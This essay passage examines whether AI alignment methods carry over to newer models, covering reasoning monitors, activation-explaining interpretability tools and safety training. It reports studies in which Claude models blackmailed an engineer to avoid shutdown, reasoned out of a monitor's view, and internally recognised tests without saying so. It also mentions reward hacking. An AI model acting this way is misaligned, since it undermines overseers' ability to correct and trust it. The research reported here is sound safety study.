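More capable models have already weakened the assumption that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals less to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning may still reveal a lot on the hardest tasks, but as models improve, they can do more difficult tasks without writing anything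 down. Ordinary progress can therefore make monitoring written reasoning less effective, even without a paradigm shift.

Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. It used to aim for a full account of how a network works, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as ways to monitor reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

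*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to contain useful information. When the researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

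Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools also depend more on language models than the older ones do. Researchers can look for the images or sentences that activate a neuron in almost any network. But if a network can't write, a copy of it can't describe its own activity, and researchers would have to find another way to produce the descriptions.

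### Alignment training in new situations

Safety training can fail even when the kind of model stays the same. Anthropic used almost only ordinary conversations to train its Claude 4 models to behave well. This had worked while people mostly used Claude to chat. But when researchers put the models in fictional dilemmas where they could use tools, some models seriously misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

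Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI. To find a remedy, the researchers tried different kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

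| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of those examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. This is surprising because the AI in the advice was only discussing a dilemma that the user faced. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the test's, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from the test, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic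 hadn't trained on such dilemmas.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training on it, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to better fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment training ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents.

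Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' report, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts partly agree, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious method, training on examples close to the test, generalized poorly. They found some exceptions, mostly on older and smaller models, and their tests covered a limited range of situations.

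Neither account is evidence about whether the methods would work on a new kind of AI. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how their methods work across model sizes, and they warn that the methods may need to change as models become more capable. The methods also probably succeeded for a reason specific to language models. If a model learns from fiction how an AI behaves, better fiction can improve its behaviour. An AI that learned its goals from rewards might learn from the same stories only what people like to write.

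### What the cases have in common

A natural guess is that a method's chances depend on how much the AI changes, but these cases don't fit that well.

| Method | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Almost everything, from game players to language models | Developers kept the central idea and rebuilt the rest |
| Reading single neurons | Almost everything, from image networks to language models | Most researchers gave it up, perhaps wrongly |
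| Steering, the tuned lens and probes | The architecture | They mostly worked without major changes |
| Reading written reasoning | The models became more capable | It became less informative |
| Safety training based on chats | The models began using tools | It failed until developers broadened the training |

A method's assumptions seem to matter more. Preference learning needs only behaviour that people can compare and a system that can learn from rewards. Safety training based on chats assumed that the model would still be used for chat, and it failed when the same model was put to a new use. Several of the newest methods rely on a model's ability to write, or on what it has learned from human stories. This may make them work better than older methods on language models, but also make them less likely to transfer to other kinds of AI.

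Descriptions of alignment problems have lasted better than solutions. Reward hacking is as recognisable in a coding agent as in an Atari player, while researchers have mostly abandoned penalties on side effects. But this comparison somewhat favours descriptions, because a description can seem right when it fits only loosely, whereas a technique has to work. "The system does what you rewarded instead of what you wanted" would apply to almost any system that people train with rewards.

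Selection also makes the record look better than it is. Suppose researchers proposed 30 alignment methods in 2016 and three survived. If people now remember all three successes but only three of the 27 failures, the survival rate will seem to be half instead of a tenth. Selection affects the 2016 list less, because Amodei and colleagues wrote down several possible solutions before anyone knew which would work. But people still read that list partly because the problems it describes turned out to matter.

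Some of these ideas may also have lasted because of who held them. Dario Amodei worked on the 2016 list and both studies of Atari games before co-founding Anthropic. Chris Olah, another co-founder, worked on the list, the early research on neurons and the 2026 study of Claude's training. Jan Leike worked on both Atari studies and the 2026 study. Researchers who go on to lead the laboratories that build the next kind of AI can take their favourite methods with them, and an equally good method might disappear if its inventors went elsewhere.

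A fairer test would take every alignment method published in a given year, including forgotten ones, and try each on later systems. Even that would leave out the change Byrnes expects, from language models to something else. Preference learning and the study of neurons both moved to language models from other kinds of AI, and no method in these cases has yet had to make the change Byrnes expects.
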